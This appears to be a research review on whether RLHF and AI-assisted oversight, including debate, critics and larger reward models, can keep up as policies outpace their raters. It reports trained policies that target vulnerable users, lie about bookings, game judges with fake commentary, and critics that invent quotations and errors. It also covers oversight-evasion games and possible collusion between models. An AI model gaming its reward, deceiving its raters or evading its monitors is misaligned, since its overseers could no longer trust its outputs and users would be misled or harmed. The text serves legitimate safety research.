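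Real users would rarely all reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users who did. The policy learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and to behave properly with everyone else. If 2% of users approve only of harmful encouragement and the rest approve only of sound advice, a policy gets approval 98% of the time by giving everyone sound advice, 2% of the time by encouraging everyone, and every time by telling the two groups apart and giving each what it approves of.

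Targeting also made the harm hard to find. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity couldn't distinguish the policy trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original model. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. In some settings, it worked better to filter out conversations that another AI model classified as harmful. In the booking setting, however, the policy stopped lying about bookings and instead subtly discouraged users from making them.

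This experiment required no general capability gap, because the same model played both the policy and the user in three of the four settings. The user lacked information in the booking setting, but no setting involved a capability jump. The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation and tested no real people. The results therefore support the claim that training finds users' errors, but the researchers assumed that some users make them.

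In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

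OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably made GPT‑4o's sycophancy worse, but its account doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The release began on Thursday 24 April. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

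Errors in what users reward were enough to cause the flattery. People could judge the behaviour, since experts sensed a problem just by talking to the model. There was no capability jump either, as this was one of a series of routine updates. The case is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer about a real product, and it supports the view that developers can notice and repair an exploit quickly. But this exploit was easier to notice because flattery is conspicuous and many people were using ChatGPT. A model that had learned to hide mistakes in tax advice might have pleased users for much longer.

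### Better raters and stronger models

Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' ability. Later studies give only partial evidence on whether expert raters are harder to fool and whether stronger models are better at fooling raters.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts whose knowledge closely matched a question with experts whose knowledge matched it less closely. When judging whether answers were relevant, the closely matched experts agreed with an AI judge 54.7% of the time and the less closely matched experts 43.3%. The researchers then showed both groups the judge's reasons for verdicts they had disagreed with. Both groups insisted on their own verdict about equally often, but the less closely matched experts switched to the judge's verdict more often, while the closely matched experts tended to call the difference subjective. This suggests that people with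 less expertise defer more to a model. It doesn't show that deferring led them to make more mistakes, because the study compared their verdicts with the AI judge's and not with known correct answers.

Expert raters also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then had experts review the assessments. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. No training process had selected these errors for being persuasive, so a policy trained against similar reviewers would have many undetected errors to exploit from the start.

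People may also not realise how much they miss. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators often skimmed or looked for keywords and had trouble spotting contradictions in fluent answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people who used AI to solve problems and found a gap of 32.2 percentage points between their confidence in checking its work and their actual success. A developer who relied on raters to report when a task had become too hard for them would probably learn this late.

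Better access to evidence can help people check AI answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who had the full source document with people who saw only passages selected by a search tool. The passages made simple checks quicker with little loss of accuracy, but the full document may allow more accurate checking when the task is complex. This is consistent with the reading experiment, where raters had the whole passage but no time to read it.

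*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of model strength, though it relied mostly on AI raters. To validate those raters, the researchers asked 19 students to judge answers to competition-style mathematics problems, some with the model's written justification and some without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference, about four verdicts out of 152, may be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

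The AI raters agreed moderately well with the students, so Zhu and colleagues used them to follow an 8B model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. For primary-school word problems, they looked at the model's wrong answers that the raters had misjudged when shown only the answer. Seeing the justification led the raters to the correct verdict 71.7% of the time before the model was trained on preference comparisons, but only 60.2% of the time afterwards. The researchers suggest that preference training made the wrong answers more fluent and removed clues to the mistakes.

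The study also compared seven models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models tended to produce wrong answers that were harder to catch. The gap explanation predicts this, but question difficulty could also explain it, because stronger models make fewer mistakes and their remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions. The study's measure only partly corrects for that. A stronger model may also mislead people less often overall, even if its mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose one model is wrong 40% of the time and raters accept 30% of its wrong answers, while a better model is wrong 10% of the time and raters accept 60% of its wrong answers. Accepted mistakes then fall from 12% of all answers to 6%.

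Persuasiveness may depend more on training than on general ability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people on political issues. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better prompting by up to 27%, and the researchers expect both to matter more than larger models or personalised arguments. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. The participants weren't rating outputs for training, and some of the models had been deliberately trained to persuade, which ordinary RLHF does not do. Still, a policy rewarded for winning people's approval could plausibly become more persuasive without becoming much more capable at anything else.

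## Whether AI-assisted evaluation closes the gap

The raters in most of these experiments worked alone. Many researchers reply that developers can give raters AI help, so the relevant gap is between the policy and a rater with an assistant. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces several proposals to this idea. A more capable policy is harder to check, but it may also be better at helping raters check its work.

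Whether that is enough depends on how fast the help grows. Suppose an unaided rater can judge tasks of up to $C$ hours, the policy can do tasks of up to $P$ hours, and each extra hour of policy ability adds $k$ hours to what the rater can judge with help. The capability gap is then

$$P - (C + kP) = (1-k)P - C$$

If $k$ is 1 or more, the gap never opens. If $C$ is two hours and $k$ is 0.5, it opens once the policy can do four-hour tasks. With $k$ at 0.9, it opens at 20 hours. But at METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, a policy would go from four hours to 20 in about eight months, so AI assistance with $k$ slightly below 1 only delays the gap.

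### Debate, critiques and weak-to-strong generalisation

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, a human picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so training models to win debates would make them honest.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces through the function to defend it, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

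Irving and colleagues also proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this result leaves out learning. A debate may be able to certify an answer that no practical training process would teach a model to find.

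A simpler option is to have a model write a critique and show it to the rater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early results. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and in model-written code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote outputs that were harder to critique. This supports both sides of the argument, since it leaves open whether the models' skill as critics grows faster than the difficulty of critiquing their outputs.

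Burns and colleagues offered a different reply in 2023, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a strong model on labels from an unassisted weaker model and hoped that the strong model would outperform its supervisor. This can work because the strong model may already have learned the relevant concept, such as whether a program is correct, and need only a rough indication of which concept the labels refer to.

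Experiments have shown that weak supervision can bring out abilities the supervisor lacks. This answers the critique best when the supervisor's mistakes look random. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a capable model can also learn to predict them, as Yudkowsky argues about raters. Supervising reinforcement learning is also harder than providing a fixed set of labels, because the policy's outputs keep changing.

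*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early tests of debate, which gave mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this design, in which the debaters support their claims with verified quotations from a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read.

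That kind of debate mainly makes up for information the judge lacks. When the judge could see everything and lacked only skill, debate did not consistently beat answering alone. However, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win, which earlier attempts had failed to show.

### A judge overtaken during training

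The experiment by Kenton and colleagues tests the reply most directly, because the policy became better than its judge at the task during training. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the policy's final answers were right, without seeing the correct ones. The researchers kept the judge frozen. On its own, it could solve about 67% of the held-out problems, slightly more than the policy could at the start.

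In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution and decided whether to accept it. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six of the eight accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The baseline policy got better at mathematics for a while, then got worse as its reward kept rising. It learned to add commentary in the voice of the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and asserted steps without justifying them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

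With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table gives the highest accuracy under each method, including a run that rewarded the policy for matching the known answers.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

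Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the known answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

This figure rests on a difference of two percentage points, three baseline runs, four debate runs and a single run with known answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak is probably more important than how high the peak is. When nobody has the right answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

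Part of that stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train solutions, so the solver changed less per step. That alone would delay exploitation. But debate also reached a higher peak, and later versions of the solver and critic stopped clearly beating earlier ones after about 40% of the run. This suggests the policy had settled and was not just taking longer to reach the same collapse.

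The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited the weakened judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more. With that extra round, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and one critique. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra round. More help can therefore make up for some loss of judge ability, at least over the range tested.

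### The critic exploited the judge too

In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques above a limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. They think players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

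The limit made the critic less successful at exploiting the judge, but it didn't make the critic honest. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because it got more reward for attacking. It found genuine gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

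In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt. Developers would deploy only the solver, so a dishonest critic is acceptable if it makes the solver more accurate. They concede that the critics fell short of this ideal and that a word limit might keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

In another of their experiments, they trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned reasonably well when its task was to say whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. In the formula above, $k$ depends on what the judge can learn from the assistant as well as on what the assistant knows.

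The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as in ordinary RLHF. In a preliminary run, the policy exploited this judge faster than the one that assessed a single solution. In preliminary debates, using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver gave results about the same as the baseline or worse. That supports the idea that the judge's assistance has to improve along with the policy, but it also means developers need to keep training a critic that has an incentive to mislead the judge.

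### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict whether a critic will help. They paired a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming contests and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debates, another copy of the stronger model acted as the critic and could agree or disagree. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only the proposer.

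Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Stronger model, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
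| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives, because a policy can exploit a rater that accepts wrong answers.

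In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the split, since Gemini 3 Flash gained a lot from the debates even though it could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, far fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

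Those two judges also did less checking once a critic appeared, so an assistant can make a rater less careful. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of those from consultancy but only 16–31% of those from debates. In the debates, it mostly summarised what the debaters had said.

In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so a general advantage for checking was not enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests instead, in a revised account from June, that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of ability. If so, a rater below that threshold may gain nothing from a better assistant.

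Five pairings are too few to establish either rule. The researchers also did not train a policy on the verdicts, so their critics had never learned what persuades a particular judge. This may explain why replies to the critic did not help in this experiment but helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the critic had learned to bluff.

### Success rates at a fixed gap

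Engels and colleagues estimated how oversight would fare as the overseen model pulls ahead. In their games, the chance that the overseer wins follows the formula for chess ratings:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

$E_G$ is the overseer's rating at a given oversight game, and $E_H$ is the rating of the model trying to get past it. An overseer rated 400 points lower than the model at that game wins about 9% of the time. General ability is a separate rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, and fitted lines estimate how much each point of it adds to skill at each game.

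They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point lead means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater with the correct answer | 51.7% |
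| Backdoor code | Spot a malicious flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

These estimates are projections from the fitted lines, not counts of games won. They assume that developers use the best number of intermediate overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, and that every check must succeed. For all four games, the estimates fall further as the gap grows.

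Elasky and colleagues note that debate has the highest rate, but a judge who picks a debater at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's estimated rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The overseer has no assistant in the other three games, so their low rates show how a large gap affects unaided oversight, but not how much an assistant could improve it.

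The models in these games were following instructions to evade oversight, and no policy was trained against the overseers. The games are also simplified. In the wargames, for example, a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI has escaped. The estimates support the claim that a large gap is dangerous better than they predict how often real oversight would fail.

### Whether raters can trust the helper

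If raters can't check the policy's work, they may not be able to check the AI assistant's work either. The assistant may even be the same model, trained by the same process. A developer who relies on it to find out whether feedback training has gone wrong appears to be assuming that the training worked.

Debate partly addresses the worry that an AI helping the judge may mislead it. The judge does not have to trust either side, because each earns reward by exposing the other's errors. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of this worry by telling the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. It then learned during training to ignore the instruction, and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver trained without it.

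Telling the critic to mislead the judge as well had a more lasting effect. Against the weakened judge, this critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted them. The solver still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. But an instruction is easy to train away, and the researchers left the harder case of a model that has learned to mislead for future work.

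Opposed rewards also fail if the two sides cooperate. In their post, Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try their hardest to win, and that misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude, and using rewards that discourage them from starting to. Current models would then judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results.

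This is a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity, because it requires only that the first helper be trustworthy enough. But success then depends on that starting point and on every later stage preserving what the earlier ones achieved.

Rater exploitation doesn't require collusion, though. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. In effect, they took on its accuracy, so a reward based on their verdicts would have been about as accurate as the critic and would probably have shared many of its errors.

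Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to stop it. They think a critic that keeps learning can do so. This puts less weight on how capable the judge is at any one time and more on whether the evaluation changes with the policy.

### Blind spots that models share

An honest critic can't help with an error that it fails to detect, and models increasingly make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

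Suppose a policy's wrong answer gets past the judge with probability $f_1$ and past the critic with probability $f_2$. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, both miss it with probability

$$f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

If a human rater and an AI critic each miss 30% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, 9% of wrong answers get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about 14% do. If they make identical errors, 30% do, and the critic adds nothing. Training can make matters worse, because the wrong answers that both miss earn the most reward.

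*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this by having two models judge the same claims. Both models accepted the same 13.3% of the false claims. The researchers also tried probes, small classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. At the same overall acceptance rate, the probes reduced shared mistakes to 9.1%. They did so by being more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' stated verdicts (0.28 against 0.25).

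Researchers can catch some of these errors without knowing the answers by giving the models a claim and its negation. If two models accept both, they have made the same mistake. This test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Developers can also use critics from different companies, which should help because their errors are less correlated. But a policy can learn to satisfy a mixed panel, as Zhou's did when it was trained against three judges at once. Human raters' blind spots may overlap less with those of models, though human raters would be slower and more expensive. The objection about correlated errors also doesn't depend on a capability gap, since a policy, a critic and a judge of equal ability can all miss the same error.

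### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes described it in 2020, after it had turned up in practice debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But finding a false one requires factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that quickly on an ordinary computer for large enough numbers. The honest debater has to guess which range to challenge, the dishonest debater divides that range again, and the human usually ends up checking a small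 claim that is true.

The honest debater in this example is as capable as the liar. Making both somewhat stronger wouldn't help, because the liar could choose a larger number.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A "prover" breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an "estimator" gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick an estimate and label it too high or too low. Its reward is larger if the estimate is badly wrong in that direction.

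In the example, the estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A dishonest prover therefore gains very little, and the estimator never has to factor the number.

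This defence has a drawback, because an estimator could do the same to an honest argument that needs all ten claims to be true. The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to stable arguments, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. Here $\rho$ is a modest number that measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the smaller claims.

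An argument that depends on ten claims all being true has $\rho = 10$, and one that depends on a hundred has $\rho = 100$. Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence have a much lower $\rho$. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects correct claims as well as false ones.

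The researchers found an error in the theorem's original definition of stability and published a corrected version in July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) then gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In this protocol, the second debater can either win the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive or choose one of the smaller claims at random to examine next.

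In the drug example, a random choice has at least a one-in-four chance of landing on a false claim. If the argument goes three levels deep, one debate catches the lie with probability at least $1/4^3$, or 1 in 64, and about 190 debates are enough to catch it 95% of the time. With 99 studies or claims at each level, a full check would cover about 970,000. The new protocol also makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average.

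Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions and recording the answers. But their proofs, like those for the earlier protocol, assume that people answer the final, simplest questions correctly. The critique of RLHF disputes that assumption. Breaking up a task can bring it within a rater's ability, but it doesn't correct a rater whose systematic preference for confident answers extends to the smaller questions. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

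There is little evidence yet on whether training would find the honest strategy. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator did not improve reliably, the prover hardly changed, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the main one. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn, but they don't regard the result as a refutation. The models were so small and learned so little that the result is almost no evidence of how a capable prover would behave, and Guan and Hou did not test hidden flaws.

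### Tasks without checkable answers

Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. both needed tasks with known answers to measure whether debate worked. Neither group claims to have shown that its results carry over to open-ended research, advice or writing.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI-assisted evaluation closes the gap. As Cotra argued, evidence settles less in economics or public policy than in mathematics, so a critic in those fields may only be able to point to an assumption that reasonable people dispute. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder in such cases to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments. In mathematics, what their policies learned about convincing the judge also transferred to new problems more easily than what they learned about solving them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same across questions,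 so tricks learned on a few tasks could work on many.

Open-ended tasks might suit debate better in one respect, though. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end with the correct number, so noticing a bad step was not enough. In a research report, a bad step is itself a reason to give less reward. The stability condition also fits arguments from many pieces of evidence better than it fits long proofs.

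Carro and colleagues come closer to these tasks by testing people on claims they could not easily check. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

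The result is encouraging because the judges were human and the AI arguing alone stands in for ordinary RLHF. But 57.6% is not much better than chance, and the group that read debates started lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers did not train the debaters against these judges, so a policy that had learned what persuades them might do more harm.

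Debate was less reliable with AI judges, which matters because developers would need them for most training. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. Using more AI judges did not significantly help. When judges of the same kind discussed a question, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In mixed groups, the opposite was true.

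Even these questions had known answers. To test debate on questions without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge as a substitute for the truth. That could reveal tricks that work only on the small judge, but it would miss any that work on both judges, like those Liu and colleagues' policy learned.

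## Whether larger reward models close the gap

Critiques and debate are meant to improve the judging. Another reply is to improve the reward model. If policies exploit it because it is small and crude, developers can make it larger and train it on more comparisons.

How much that helps depends on where the error comes from. Let $\hat{R}(y)$ be the reward model's score for output $y$, with $R(y)$ the rater's score and $Q(y)$ true quality, as before. Then

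$$\hat{R}(y) - Q(y) = \underbrace{\hat{R}(y) - R(y)}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{R(y) - Q(y)}_{\text{rater error}}$$

Fitting error is the reward model's failure to predict what raters would say. The Pong player that volleyed forever exploited fitting error, since anyone watching could see that it never scored, but the robot hand exploited rater error, because raters approved of what it did.

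A larger reward model with more data can shrink the fitting error, perhaps almost to nothing. But a reward model that fits the raters perfectly also reproduces their systematic mistakes. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a perfect reward model then scores the longer answer about 0.41 points higher. If the policy originally wrote the two answers equally often, and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy writes the longer one 98% of the time, even though the reward model has no fitting error.

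More comparisons don't help with systematic errors, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can share such errors.

### A large model in place of the truth

Overoptimisation means training past the point where a higher reward still brings higher quality. Measuring it with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of a "gold" reward model in place of true quality. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from an earlier OpenAI project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each one and recorded how the gold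 score changed.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ outputs and the small reward model picks one, with no further training. The other method was reinforcement learning, without a drift penalty in most runs. For both, they measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ the divergence has a simple formula:

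$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The small reward model's own score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the drift penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much quality the optimisation gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ is how quickly that gain declines.

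The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 samples. Picking from more samples makes the chosen output worse. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.20, the peak moves to $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, and rises by a quarter. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore lets a developer search about nine times as many outputs before quality starts to fall, but doesn't prevent the decline.

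Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as size grew. That curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so with $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 2.7 to 4.5. (Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ does for the same gain, so the distances aren't comparable between the two methods.)

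Independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced these falls, because harder selection with such errors still improves quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the falls mostly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

The researchers also varied the capability gap by optimising policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the reward model overstated their quality by almost the same amount. The larger policy gained less, but only because it started out better. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Making the policy five times larger therefore didn't make it exploit its reward model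 more, even when the smaller policy was already a hundred times the reward model's size. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, though, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward.

### Why the design leaves out rater error

The gold model in this experiment is both the rater and the ground truth, so rater error is zero by construction. If the people whose ratings trained the gold model liked flattery, the gold model probably scores it highly too, and a policy that learned to flatter would count as having improved. The experiment can't detect any mistake that all human raters share, because the gold model would make the same mistake.

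Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and cite OpenAI's robot hand as an example of what they left out. Their curves describe how a policy exploits an inaccurate copy of the rater, whereas the critique of RLHF is mainly about what happens when the copy is accurate.

The same distinction applies to the analysis of fresh comparisons. If developers split the optimisation into $k$ rounds and fit a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$ under some simplifying assumptions. The gain is large when $\beta$ is large but, as in the Pong example, the new comparisons correct only the fitting error.

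### More comparisons, and judges larger than the policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They tested how much extra comparisons help, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. As they increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This is very slow growth, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 41%.

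For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted badly in every case. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, as one would expect of random mistakes. Aouad and colleagues did not try reversing a third of the labels in a consistent direction, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

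Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits those methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Creative writing is a harder test because no program can check a story. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write short stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compared two stories and wrote a verdict. The researchers had fitted the 32-billion-parameter gold model to Reddit votes on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

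Larger judges mostly produced policies that the gold model rated higher, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A 4B policy trained with a 14B non-reasoning judge was rated about 160 Elo points higher than one trained with a 4B non-reasoning judge, so the gold model would pick its stories over the other's about 72% of the time. No judge was large enough for its remaining errors to stop mattering.

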